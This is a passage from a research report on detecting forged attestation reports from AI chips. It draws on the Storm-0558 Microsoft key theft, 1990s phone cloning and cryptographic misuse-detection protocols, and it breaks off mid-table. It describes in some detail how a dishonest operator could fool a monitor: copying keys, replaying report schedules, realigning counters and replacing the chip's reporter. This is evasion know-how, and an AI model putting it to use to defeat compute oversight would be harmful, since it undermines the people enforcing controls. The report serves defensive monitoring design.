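| 3 July 2023 | Microsoft blocks the remaining tokens for affected personal accounts |

The certificate's dates come from Wiz, which found old copies of Microsoft's list in an internet archive. The dates for blocking the key come from Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also that Microsoft discovered the key's role only on 26 June. Microsoft's dates are more plausible and fit Wiz's finding that the key disappeared from the list between 27 June and 5 July.

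The stolen key's certificate had expired two years before the forgeries, but they still worked, evidently because verifiers trusted any key on Microsoft's list, whatever the date on its certificate. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a replacement led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.

### Six weeks or seven years

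The undetected period begins with the theft, which nobody has dated. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the key left its secure signing system because of mistakes and the intruders then reached it through an engineer's account. They had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021.

The evidence for this is thin. In September 2023, Microsoft identified one file as the most likely source of the key. In March 2024, it admitted that it had never found a file of that kind containing the key. It also had no logs of the theft, because it had not kept them long enough. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still refers only to methods the company suspects the intruders used.

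The period ended on about 26 June 2023, when Microsoft realised that someone had the key. Its length depends on when the key was stolen.

| If the theft took place | The undetected period lasted |
|---|---|
| Just before the first known use, on 15 May 2023 | 42 days |
| During the network intrusion of April to August 2021 | About 22 to 27 months |
| On the day Microsoft issued the certificate, 5 April 2016 | More than seven years |

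If the intruders took the key in 2021, they had it before it could open an organisation's mailbox, because Exchange Online only began accepting such keys in 2022. Microsoft doesn't know when they discovered it worked.

The time from first known use to first alarm is much shorter, at 31 days, but may be an underestimate. When Microsoft (2023) disclosed the intrusion, it dated the first access to 15 May. The Board heard that access might have begun earlier, because the logs normally went back only 30 days. Thirty days before State called Microsoft was 17 May, so the 15 May date may mainly reflect how far back the surviving logs went. Microsoft also lists a proxy server that the group used from 9 March, though this does not prove that the group was forging tokens by then.

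The State Department noticed the intruders much faster. It told the FBI that they had accessed its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June, so it took about two days to notice them. For most of the 31 days, the intruders were reading the mail of people and organisations that had not noticed them.

### The rule that noticed

State's security team had written an alert rule called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log in which Exchange Online records each time someone opens items in a mailbox, along with an identifier for the application they used. From this log, the team had listed the applications that normally read State's mail. The team had three years' experience investigating odd mailbox access.

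In mid-June, the access log showed an application reading mail that it did not normally read. This was the only evidence at first, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

The rule behind the alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent. State rated the event as moderate but investigated it, and by 19 June it had confirmed that someone had broken into six accounts.

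Location and time of access were less useful signs. The intruders sometimes connected through servers near their targets, which would have weakened a check on location. Microsoft later found that they mostly worked from midnight to 9 a.m. UTC on weekdays, which is office hours in China but evening and night in Washington. A rule against access outside working hours might have flagged this activity, but it would also have flagged diplomats who travel or work late.

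CISA imitated the intruders' method of downloading mail and concluded that they could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries in the log. Microsoft's servers wrote the log, and a forged token gave the intruders no control over it.

### From an odd application to a stolen key

State's alert showed that someone was reading its mail but not how. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on State's devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from British victims and found nothing useful. Meanwhile, the intruders accessed six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June.

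Microsoft's analysts ruled out stolen tokens after comparing the logins with the company's logs of the tokens it had issued. A stolen token would have appeared in those logs, but these logins matched nothing there. The analysts next suspected a stolen key for organisations' accounts, and then found that the signatures had been made with the old consumer key.

The stolen key was a consumer key. No Microsoft system used consumer keys to sign tokens for organisations, and by 2023 this key was not supposed to sign anything. Every token it had recently signed was therefore a forgery, so Microsoft could identify the victims by searching its logs for the key. It eventually counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts.

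If the thief had stolen a current key of the right kind, the forged tokens would have been signed with the same key as millions of genuine ones, and Microsoft would have had to find them by checking for tokens missing from its records. Someone who steals the attestation key of a working GPU has the same advantage, because the verifier normally receives reports signed with that key every day.

### Victims without logs

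Few of the other victims, if any, had MailItemsAccessed, the log that State used. At the time, Microsoft provided it only to customers with a premium licence. Customers with the licence still had to analyse this very large log, and the Board heard that few organisations did so in detail.

The US Department of Commerce did not have the licence. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, and Microsoft's first reports dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June. Logs that Microsoft provided later showed that the intruders had been in Commerce's mail since 6 June, nine days before State noticed the intrusion. Microsoft switched on the detailed logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity, and nobody could recover the earlier data because Microsoft had not collected it.

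The British victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Owners of personal accounts were worse off, and some mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them.

The attackers may also have used the key against other services. Wiz found that it could have signed valid tokens for many other applications that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Most owners of those applications kept no record of which key had signed a token, so they couldn't check whether they had accepted forged ones. Microsoft saw forged tokens only in its email services and is confident that the intrusion went no further. The Board accepts that the key could have given access to other applications, so Microsoft's conclusion depends on how complete its own logs were.

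### The checks that Microsoft lacked

Microsoft had the information to detect the forgeries without State's help. It had a log showing that it had issued none of the tokens, but it did not compare the tokens with the log until it was investigating. The Board found that other cloud companies had stronger checks, which they had developed after a wave of attacks in 2009.

Google gives many of its login tokens a unique identifier and records it in a database. When a token comes back, Google looks up the identifier. If it is not in the database, the token is a forgery, even if its signature is valid. This check would have stopped Storm-0558 at the first attempt. It is hard to apply to chips because a GPU signs its own attestations. The record of what it has signed would have to be kept on the GPU or its host server, and the operator controls both.

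Some companies add private data to their tokens, which a forger might not know to include. The Board recommends this as an early warning but concedes that an attacker could discover the data and copy it. An operator with years of genuine reports from its own GPU would have many examples to copy from.

Replacing keys often would transfer better to AI chips. The Board suggests replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month, which would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware and replaces them automatically. By November 2025, it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign organisations' tokens into protected virtual machines.

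### An honest mailbox owner and a suspected chip owner

The State Department's experience is a fair guide to what could happen if an outsider stole a GPU's key from an honest operator. The operator would know when its own servers had sent attestations, just as the department knew which applications normally read its mail. If the monitor gave the operator a list of all reports under its GPUs' identifiers, the operator could identify any it had not sent. With one attestation a day, it could spot the first forgery within a day, provided that someone checked the list against the operator's own records.

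The comparison fails when the operator is the forger. The State Department had its own reasons to look for the truth. A dishonest operator would be answering questions about its own deception, and it also supplies the telemetry from which the monitor would learn what is normal.

The only log that the operator could not edit would be the monitor's own record of when each report arrived, from which network and with what contents. But the operator decides what goes into those reports. Storm-0558 had to guess what normal activity looked like at State, and guessed wrong about the application. An operator knows exactly when its GPU used to report and can set a script to send reports on the same schedule.

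The intruders also had to read mail to gain anything from their tokens, and reading it created the log entries that exposed them. An operator who forges health reports gains as soon as the monitor accepts them, without having to do anything else the monitor could see. State Department employees also kept using their mailboxes, so there was genuine activity to compare with the intruders'. If an operator replaces the component that reports a chip's health, there are no genuine reports to compare with the forged ones.

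A monitor that suspects the operator would therefore need someone else in the State Department's position, with separate records and a reason to check them. If the operator rents space, the building's owner could meter the electricity and notice that a rack reporting full load was drawing almost none. A customer renting the GPUs would notice if they stopped doing any work.

Such records would have to be started before anyone suspected a theft. Commerce found this out when it asked for logs that did not exist. The Board recommends that cloud companies record all access to their signing keys, and keep the records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. A monitor could apply a similar rule to reports from chips, but it would have to count the two years from the chip's retirement, because NVIDIA's GPU certificates effectively never expire.

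## Cloned mobile phones in the 1990s: measured detection from usage patterns

The State Department noticed Storm-0558 because it knew which applications normally read its mail. In the 1990s, American mobile operators used a similar method to look for stolen identities across millions of accounts. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) measured how well this worked, when hardly anyone had evaluated such methods.

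### Two numbers sent without encryption

An analogue mobile phone identified itself with a mobile identification number and an electronic serial number. It transmitted both at intervals whenever it was on, without encryption, and the network used them to find the account to bill. Thieves picked up the numbers by radio and programmed them into other phones, known as clones. FindLaw's *Cellular Fraud* explains that the network could not tell a clone from the genuine phone because both sent the same numbers. The phone company therefore billed the customer for the use of both phones.

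Cloning and related frauds cost the US industry about $800 million a year by 1995, according to *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001). *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight* (RCR Wireless) reports that some clones could hold up to 100 stolen identities and that the average street price of a clone fell from $1,500 to $500 or less. Criminals also valued clones because nobody could trace the calls to the caller.

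Cloning normally produced a copied identity, since the customer kept using the genuine phone. If the operator noticed nothing, the customer found the extra calls on the next bill and refused to pay for them. Cloning could therefore go undetected for a whole billing cycle.

### Which checks needed the genuine phone

Operators could use collision detection to look for two calls at once on the same account. They could also use a velocity check to look for successive calls made too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. For example, a caller would have to travel at about 7,000 miles per hour to call from New York and then from Los Angeles 20 minutes later. Both checks require the genuine phone to make calls at around the same time as the clone, so they would rarely detect a clone of a phone kept for emergencies.

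Call counters also relied on the genuine phone. The patent *Fraud prevention system and process for cellular mobile telephone networks* describes an earlier invention that numbered the calls on a customer's bill so the customer could pick out those a clone had made. In a later version, the phone and the network each kept a count, and the two counts would disagree once the genuine phone made a call after the clone had made one.

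Radio fingerprinting worked even if the genuine phone was off, because the operator only needed an earlier recording of its signal. The equipment measured the signal's amplitude and frequency, which differ slightly between individual phones, and could disconnect a clone within a fraction of a second, according to Urgent Communications. A monitor of AI chips has no such signal to measure, because a GPU's report arrives over a network as data.

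Operators also kept lists of numbers that known cloners had called, and compared each account's calls with its own past pattern.

| Check | What the operator compared | Did the genuine phone have to be active? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The times of calls on one account | Yes, during the clone's call |
| Velocity | The distance and time between consecutive calls | Yes, shortly before or after the clone's call |
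| Call counter | The phone's count of calls and the network's | Yes, at least once after the clone's first call |
| Radio fingerprint | The phone's signal and an earlier recording | No |
| Dialled numbers | The numbers called and a list from past fraud | No |
| Usage profile | Today's calls and the account's past pattern | No, but the operator needed a record of past genuine calls |

A usage profile can in principle expose an impostor, but only if the impostor behaves differently from the device it replaced. Phone cloners had no reason to imitate their victims' calling habits and usually could not have known them.

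### Learning rules from defrauded accounts

Fawcett and Provost worked for NYNEX, a telephone company, and had four months of call records from users in the New York City area. Each record had 31 attributes, including the call's duration, origin and destination. The researchers added others, such as the time of day, and kept some of the attributes secret for security reasons.

The researchers first tried to classify individual calls as genuine or fraudulent, but failed. Honest customers sometimes make odd calls, and a call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there but strange for a customer in Boston. They therefore judged a whole day's calls on an account together and compared them with that account's normal use. They built their detector, DC-1, in four steps.

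1. **Finding rules.** A program examined 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls. Within each defrauded account, it looked for features that separated the fraudulent calls from the customer's own. In one account, for example, a call made at night from the Bronx had an 89% chance of being fraudulent.
2. **Selecting rules.** The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts. The researchers kept 99, which were enough to cover the accounts.
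3. **Profiling customers.** They turned each rule into two monitors, which measured how often a customer's normal calls fitted the rule over 30 days without fraud. One recorded the highest daily number of matching calls. The other recorded the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the daily airtime.
4. **Combining the evidence.** The researchers reduced the 198 monitors to 11. DC-1 gave each monitor's output a weight and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold.

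Suppose a customer normally spends five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the account shows 15 minutes one night, the second kind of monitor returns

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{15-5}{2} = 5.$$

A customer who often called from the Bronx at night would have a higher mean, so the same 15 minutes might produce no warning.

Looking for rules within each account mattered. If cloners used New York identities in Los Angeles and Los Angeles identities in New York, a program that pooled all the calls could not use a call's origin to detect fraud. When the researchers did pool the calls, the resulting detectors cost about 60% more than DC-1, even after they added customer profiles.

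### Missed fraud against false alarms

Fawcett and Provost tested the detectors on accounts they had not used for training. Each test covered 5,000 account-days, 20% of which contained fraud. They repeated the test ten times with different accounts. They estimated that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost 40 cents per minute of airtime.

| Detector | Best accuracy | Lowest cost | Accuracy at lowest cost |
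|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | 20% | $20,000 | 20% |
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 | 80% |
| Collisions and velocities | 82% | $17,578 | 82% |
| Unusually high usage | 88% | $6,938 | 85% |
| Best single DC-1 monitor | 89% | $7,940 | 85% |
| Thirteen hand-built checks combined | 90% | $6,557 | 88% |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 | 91% |
| DC-1 and the hand-built checks | 92% | $5,078 | 91% |

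DC-1 cut the cost by 70% compared with raising no alarms. Its best single monitor checked only for evening calls from customers who did not normally make them. Watching only for a jump in usage did nearly as well as the thirteen hand-built checks. However, Fawcett and Provost warn that false alarms from this method would affect an operator's best customers, who might switch to another operator.

To the researchers' surprise, the collision and velocity checks saved only $533, less than the variation between test runs. Their alarms were usually correct once the researchers had corrected for cell sites whose clocks disagreed, but on many days the clone's calls never conflicted with the customer's. An equivalent check should work better for AI chips, because a genuine chip that reports on a schedule is never silent for as long as a phone kept for emergencies.

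At these prices, a false alarm costs as much as 12.5 minutes of missed fraud. The average fraudulent day had about 45 minutes of fraud, worth $18, so it made sense to accept three false alarms to catch one such day. Fawcett and Provost adjusted each detector's threshold to minimise cost rather than errors, so several lost some accuracy. At its cheapest setting, DC-1 made about 450 errors per test. Even if all of these were false alarms, they would account for only $2,250 of its cost, so more than half of the cost came from fraud it missed.

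The best threshold also depends on how common fraud is. If only 1% of the 5,000 account-days had contained fraud, ignoring it would have cost about $900, while raising an alarm on every account-day would have cost $24,750. Fawcett and Provost found that a detector tuned for 20% fraud cost more than a retrained one when the share of fraud changed, and that the gap grew as the share moved further from 20%.

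The study scored each day separately and did not report how many days passed before the first alarm on an account. It therefore shows how often a day's fraud was noticeable, but not how long fraud went undetected.

### Customers who disputed their bills

DC-1 learned to detect fraud from calls that had been labeled as fraudulent after customers disputed their bills. A customer and a company representative agreed on the dates of the fraud, and the company credited the calls in that period except those that were obviously the customer's own. The two did not usually review the calls individually, and if they disagreed about the dates, the representative normally accepted the customer's longer period.

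Some labels were therefore wrong. Fawcett and Provost discarded credited calls to numbers the customer had also called at other times, and they discarded days with less than five minutes of fraud. They also waited two weeks before collecting the data to give more customers time to report recent fraud.

The learning program also found some suspiciously good signs of fraud, such as a cell site numbered 0. These came from the billing system, which sometimes erased or replaced parts of a record when the company credited a call, so the program had learned to recognise refunds. The researchers found five or six such values and removed the affected records.

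A monitor of AI chips would start with no confirmed forgeries to train on, and operators who forged their own reports would not supply any. The monitor could train on simulated forgeries, but real forgers might behave differently.

The alternative is to learn only what normal behaviour looks like. A workshop report by Fawcett, Haimowitz and colleagues (1998), *AI Approaches to Fraud Detection and Risk Management*, describes three such attempts, prompted by concern that examples of fraud may be scarce and will never be complete. In one of them, *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, Burge and Shawe-Taylor (1997) built profiles from the call records of the British operator Vodafone and let them adapt to seasonal and long-term changes. Such a detector can flag unusual behaviour, but without examples of fraud it can't learn which kinds are fraudulent.

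### Cloned radio tags and missing readings

Companies track goods from factory to shop with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. The cheapest tags send a fixed number that a counterfeiter can copy. In *How to Secure Supply Chains Against Counterfeit Products Using Low-Cost RFID*, Lehtonen (2009) looked for copies with a method that learned only from genuine products.

The method estimates from past journeys how likely a product is to go from one location to the next, and raises an alarm if a tag makes a very unlikely move. A packet last seen at a Dutch wholesaler, for example, should not next appear at a British factory. But readers sometimes miss a tag, so a genuine product that passes through a warehouse unread seems to jump from the stop before it to the stop after it.

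Lehtonen tested this in a simulation of a real medicine supply chain that ended at a London hospital. The simulation included 10,500 genuine products and 224 counterfeits with copied tags. When set to raise no false alarms, the basic method detected fewer than 30% of the counterfeits at their first reading. Lehtonen then added a filter that filled in probable missing readings. When readers missed 1% of tags, the filter increased the share of counterfeits the method could detect without false alarms from zero to about 80%.

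Allowing some false alarms would have caught more counterfeits. But the genuine products could generate more than 130,000 readings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would have meant about 1,300 false alarms, compared with 224 counterfeits.

When a counterfeit appeared where the genuine product was due next, the method wrongly accepted the counterfeit and raised an alarm when the genuine product arrived. Larger gaps in the record weaken detection further. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels point out in *Tailing RFID Tags for Clone Detection* that counterfeiters can introduce cloned tags undetected in parts of a supply chain where nobody takes readings.

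*Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) proposed writing a new random number to the tag at every reading, so that a copy and the original soon hold different numbers. The paper used records of access cards in a building to estimate how quickly this would expose a copy. If a thief waited two hours before using a copied card, there was a 41% chance that the owner had used the original in the meantime, and the copy would then trigger an alarm on first use. After 24 hours the chance was 72%. Owners eventually used their cards again in 99.15% of cases, which would expose the copy even if the thief had used it first.

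In the other 0.85% of cases the genuine card never returned, so a copy would have raised no alarm. Replacing a chip's genuine health reporter with a forged one would also raise no alarm, because the genuine reporter never returns.

For comparison, Lehtonen and colleagues cite Deckard, an earlier system that looked for unusual patterns in the same card records. It detected 76% of cloned cards but raised false alarms for 8% of genuine uses. If clones accounted for 1% of all uses, fewer than one alarm in ten would have involved a clone.

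### How the operators stopped cloning

Cloning declined sharply in the late 1990s. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) reports figures from the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), the operators' trade body. Losses from all wireless fraud fell from more than $800 million in 1996 to about $150 million in 1998. Only half of the 1998 losses came from cloning and other technical fraud. The rest came from people who signed up under false identities or with no intention of paying.

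These figures are uncertain. *Fraud Shows First Decline* (Gregson, 1998) reported a CTIA forecast of just under $200 million for 1998 and an estimate of $450 million from a manager at the operator AirTouch. Call prices were also falling, so each fraudulent call cost the operators less. But fraud clearly declined, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated cloning by the end of the decade.

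The most important countermeasure was probably cryptographic authentication. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets* explains that each phone held its own secret key and used the same algorithm as the network. The phone could prove it had the key without transmitting it, so a thief could no longer make a clone just by listening to the radio signal. In 1995, the cryptologist Tom Berson predicted in a study for CTIA that authentication would eliminate cloning as the industry knew it, according to RCR Wireless' *Authentication Solution to Stop Ping Phone Fraud*.

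Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile (1997), whose fraud department had advised Fawcett and Provost, introduced authentication in May 1996 and reported a 70% fall in fraud by March 1997. It credited authentication and radio fingerprinting, and treated pattern detection as a second line of defence. Bell Atlantic Mobile (1998) reported a further 74% fall in losses during 1997 and also credited its new digital service. The company introduced these measures together, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed. CTIA credited an "arsenal of containment tools rather than a single magic bullet", including usage profiles.

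GPU attestation already depends on the same remedy, so the theft of a key puts the monitor back where the operators were before authentication.

Pattern detection still mattered because about 30 million American phones could not use authentication in 1997, and replacing them took years. Some criminals adapted by using phones that switched to a new stolen identity after every call, which left too little activity on any one account for profiling to detect. Others used clones outside the home operator's area, where the operator could not see the calls immediately. Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile's roaming fraud fell by 57%, compared with 74% in its own area, and the company asked other operators to share fraud information and connect their authentication systems to its own.

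## Protocols that reveal a stolen key, and the case they cannot catch

Phone operators who searched for clones by their calling patterns had to accept some false alarms to catch fraud. Cryptographers have tried to avoid this trade-off with protocols in which a mismatch can occur only if someone has misused a key. Such protocols are hard to design. ANSI-41, a specification for mobile phone networks, included a clone check that was supposed to let operators cut off clones automatically. According to *Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, 2018), the check raised so many false alarms that it was useless.

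### Alarms that are never false

In 2017, Milner, Cremers and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, worked out what such protocols can and cannot detect. They call detection sound if it never produces a false alarm. Their definition uses a trace $tr$, a list of everything the participants and the attacker did, in order. Detection is sound if, for every trace that can occur and every key $k$,

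$$\mathrm{detect}(k) \in tr \implies \mathrm{compromise}(k) \in tr.$$

An alarm about a key can then occur only if an attacker has obtained that key, so a monitor could revoke it without waiting for an analyst.

The definition doesn't require an alarm after every theft, which would be impossible. Copying a key changes nothing that the other participants can observe, so they can only detect its misuse. A theft therefore goes undetected at least until the thief first signs something with the key.

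Milner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. The simplest is a message that no honest participant would ever send, such as a signed statement that the sender stole the key. Thieves rarely send such a message, but Storm-0558 came close when it used a consumer key to sign organisations' tokens.

Two messages can also contradict each other even if each would be acceptable alone. For example, if a chip numbers its reports, the monitor should never receive two different reports numbered 7. To detect such a conflict, the monitor has to keep some record of earlier reports.

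Finally, an observer may see a message that should exist only if the observer had taken some earlier action, and know that it never took that action. Microsoft had this kind of evidence once it compared the forged tokens with its own log. Only the party that should have acted first can use this evidence.

Milner and colleagues prove that any misuse the participants can observe takes one of these forms. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't link a GPU's report to its previous report, so a verifier that judges each report separately can catch only impossible reports.

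### Four check-ins with a counter

One way to link reports is to count them. In Milner and colleagues' example, two people exchange signed messages, and each has a signing key and a counter that starts at zero. The same protocol would work for a chip and its monitor.

1. The monitor sends a signed challenge with a fresh nonce, the chip's previous nonce and the current value of the monitor's counter.
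2. The chip checks that the counter in the challenge equals its own. It then adds one to its counter and signs a report containing the new value, the monitor's nonce and a fresh nonce of its own.
3. The monitor adds one to its counter and checks that the two values agree.

Suppose a thief copies the chip's key and counter after the second check-in, intercepts the third challenge and answers it.

| Check-in | Who answers | Monitor's counter | Chip's counter |
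|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The chip | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The thief | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | The chip | The challenge contains 3 | Still 2, so the chip notices a mismatch |

The third check-in looks normal to the monitor. The mismatch appears at the fourth, when the monitor and the genuine chip first communicate after the forgery. With daily check-ins, this happens about a day after the forgery. Milner and colleagues proposed a similar counter for Keyless SSL, a system in which the internet company Cloudflare's servers contact a customer's server roughly every two hours. A forgery there could be detected within hours.

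A thief who has also stolen the monitor's signing key can hide the forgery. Before the fourth check-in, the thief poses as the monitor and sends the chip a false challenge containing the number 2. The chip answers and moves its counter to 3, which matches the monitor's. The thief then sends one more false message to each side so that the nonces match again. This leaves the monitor and the chip in the same state as if the thief had never interfered, because their counters record how many messages they exchanged but not their contents.

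Stealing the monitor's key might be difficult, but a thief doesn't need it if the protocol uses a weaker counter. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (Yadav and Seamons, 2023) examines hardware security keys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. Each key sends a counter, and the website accepts any value higher than the last one it received. If both counters are at 100 when a thief borrows the key and clones it, the thief can send the original 20 dummy requests, which raise its counter to 120 while the website's stays at 100. The clone can then log in up to 20 times before the owner's next login without causing a mismatch.

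An operator could use the same trick on a GPU that counted every attestation its server requested. To prevent this, the GPU would have to advance its counter only for challenges signed by the monitor.

Yadav and Seamons also found that a correct alarm can go unrecognized. When they triggered clone detection on popular websites, none of the error messages mentioned a possible attack. The owner could eventually log in by retrying, because each failed attempt advanced the genuine key's counter. They showed GitHub's message to 80 people and asked what might have caused it. The answers included dust in the USB port and a wrong password, but nobody suspected an attack. A monitor that automatically retried failed check-ins could let a theft go unnoticed in the same way.

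The monitor also has to decide which reporter to distrust. A counter mismatch does not show whether the clone or the original is logging in, according to the web standard for these keys, as quoted in W3C's *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*. In the four check-ins above, the monitor's counter agrees with the thief's, so the genuine chip seems to be wrong. The monitor would have to stop trusting both until someone had inspected the chip.

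### Four check-ins with a hash chain

A hash chain removes the thief's chance to realign the two sides. Instead of a counter, the chip and the monitor each keep a hash that depends on every nonce they have exchanged. In a slightly simplified version of Milner and colleagues' example, they update it after check-in $i$ as

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i, c_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $m_i$ is the monitor's nonce and $c_i$ is the chip's. Each side includes its current hash in its next message.

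After two honest check-ins, both sides have $h_2$. The thief answers the third challenge with a nonce $c'_3$, and the monitor computes

$$h'_3 = H(h_2, m_3, c'_3).$$

The genuine chip still has $h_2$. The fourth challenge contains $h'_3$, so the mismatch appears at the same moment as with the counter.

Suppose the thief also has the monitor's key and sends the chip a false challenge before the fourth check-in. The chip picks its own random nonce $c_3$ and adds it to the chain. The result would equal $h'_3$ only if the chip picked $c'_3$ by chance or the thief found two different inputs with the same hash, and neither is feasible. The thief can't return the monitor to $h_2$ either, since no message removes a nonce from the chain. To avoid discovery, the thief has to keep intercepting every message between the chip and the monitor.

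For health reports, the chain should cover the measurements as well as the nonces. Otherwise, an operator with the stolen key could pass each challenge to the genuine chip, take the nonce from its answer, and sign a new report with that nonce and false measurements. The chip and the monitor would add the same nonces, so their chains would match. If the chain also covered the measurements, the chip would record the true ones and the monitor the false ones, and the next challenge to reach the chip would contain a hash that didn't match the chip's own.

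### A new secret at every check-in

If the nonces travel unencrypted, a thief who can read the traffic can keep a stolen copy of the chain up to date, so someone who took a chip's key in January could wait until June to use it. Milner and colleagues' strongest protocol prevents this by having the device create a new temporary key pair for each session. The device signs a commitment with the private key and must prove at the next session that it still has that key. A stolen copy becomes outdated as soon as the genuine device reports again.

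They applied this to the Common Access Card, the identity card of US military personnel. Suppose someone clones a card on Monday and the owner uses the original on Tuesday. The clone will trigger an alarm on its first use, before it opens a door. If the thief uses the clone first, it will work, but the owner's next use of the original will reveal the clone. Rewriting a random number on a radio tag at every reading has much the same effect.

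Milner and colleagues consider the danger that a card supplier might keep copies of keys during manufacture. The equivalent for AI chips would be someone copying keys in the factory or during delivery. This protocol would make those copies useless after the genuine chip's next check-in. However, it requires the chip to have secure memory it can rewrite, unlike the fuses that hold an H100's identity key.

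### When the genuine chip never reports again

All these protocols raise an alarm only if the genuine chip communicates with the monitor after the forgery. They are effective against a copied identity, but they cannot detect a forger who has replaced the chip as the reporter, because the genuine chip no longer sends the monitor anything.

Suppose an operator copies everything from the chip after the second check-in, including the attestation key, the hash chain and the current temporary key. The operator loads the copy onto an ordinary server and disconnects the chip from the monitor. At the third check-in, the server answers with the correct hash and a fresh nonce, and the monitor updates its chain. At the fourth, the server's chain matches the monitor's updated chain, so it answers correctly again. The chip's own record stops at $h_2$, but the chip never sends that record to anyone.

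Milner and colleagues prove that no protocol can detect this soundly. The reasoning takes four steps.

1. The monitor's conclusions can depend only on what it has sent, received and recorded.
2. If the forger sends exactly what the chip would have sent, the monitor's record is one that an honest chip could also have produced.
3. Any rule the monitor applies to that record gives the same answer in both cases.
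4. A rule that raised an alarm about the forger would therefore also raise one about an honest chip, and so would not be sound.

The proof also covers several observers who pool everything they know, as long as the forgery has affected none of them differently. Milner and colleagues compare the situation to an impostor taking over a dead person's life.

If forged reports follow the same pattern as genuine ones, a statistical detector will flag both equally often, so accepting some false alarms wouldn't help it tell them apart. The forger can be caught only if they make a mistake or are asked for something that only the genuine chip can provide.

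A hash chain could still be useful if an inspector later gained access to the chip. The inspector could read its last hash and compare it with the monitor's records. If it matched $h_2$, the chip had taken part in the first two check-ins but not in the third. The monitor would then know which reports to discard, which it couldn't learn from revocation alone. This assumes that the operator could not write a newer hash into the chip before the inspection, but someone able to extract a chip's secrets might be able to.

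### A second secret and a waiting period

Just and van Oorschot, who described the stages from a key's theft to its revocation, also proposed schemes in which a stolen signing key is not enough on its own. In the first, the key's owner shares a second secret, $K$, with a trusted register.

1. The owner signs a message and uses $K$ to compute a keyed checksum of the signature.
2. The owner sends the signature and the checksum to the register.
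3. The register verifies the checksum and adds its own signature.
4. The recipient accepts the message only if it has both signatures.

A thief who has only the signing key can't get the register's signature. But Just and van Oorschot warn that two secrets stored in the same place offer no extra protection against a physical attack. If NVIDIA stored $K$ in the GPU beside the attestation key, someone who opened the chip might obtain both. Just and van Oorschot suggest keeping one secret on a computer and the other on a separate hardware token, so that a thief would probably need two attacks. The second factor doesn't have to be cryptographic, since the signer could phone the register to confirm each signature.

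The second scheme needs no additional secret. The register records the time of the owner's last signature, and the owner has to give that time when submitting the next one. If a thief has submitted a forgery in the meantime, the owner's time will be out of date. A thief who knows the correct time can still submit a forgery, but the forgery will change the time in the register.

This reveals the forgery only after the register has signed it, so Just and van Oorschot add a waiting period. The owner must check in at least once every $t$ hours, and recipients don't accept a signature until $t$ hours after it arrives. If a forgery is made at time $s$, the owner checks in by $s+t$, so the mismatch appears before anyone accepts the forgery. Recipients should wait slightly longer in practice, because news of a revocation takes time to reach them.

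For example, a GPU might check in every day at noon, and the monitor might wait 24 hours before accepting each report. If a thief forges a report at 3 p.m. on Monday, the genuine GPU's check-in reveals the mismatch at noon on Tuesday, three hours before the monitor would have accepted the forgery. If revocation could take another 12 hours, the monitor would wait 36 hours in total. Just and van Oorschot recommend waiting periods for transactions such as mergers and property sales, where a forgery would be costly and a delay is tolerable. A monitor could probably tolerate a delay too, by treating each report as provisional for the first day or two.

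Neither scheme stops an operator from forging its own chip's reports. The operator can use $K$ whenever it likes and can keep the time of the last signature up to date on its server. No one objects during the waiting period because the operator, who is supposed to object, is the forger.

The waiting period makes it harder for an operator to disown a genuine report of unapproved firmware by claiming that someone had already stolen the key. If every daily check-in also confirmed the previous report, the operator would have to object within a day. Just and van Oorschot note that a dishonest key owner can deliberately cause a mismatch by submitting an old time. But the operator would have to do this before the waiting period ended, when an inspector might still find the unapproved firmware on the GPU.

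### What it costs to forgive lost data

Honest devices can also fall out of sync with the monitor. A chip might crash after signing a report but before saving its new counter, or a repair might erase its memory. The monitor will raise false alarms if it treats every such failure as a theft, but if it lets chips restart the protocol, a thief with the stolen key can request a restart too.

Messaging apps face this problem whenever someone buys a new phone. *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) tested ten apps. In each test, two users exchanged messages, then the researchers cloned one user's device. The original device continued the conversation for five rounds while the clone stayed offline. The researchers then switched off the original and let the clone take over.

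The Signal protocol, which several of the apps used, changes its encryption keys as a conversation proceeds, so in theory the clone's keys should have been out of date after the five rounds.

| What happened when the clone took over | Apps |
|---|---|
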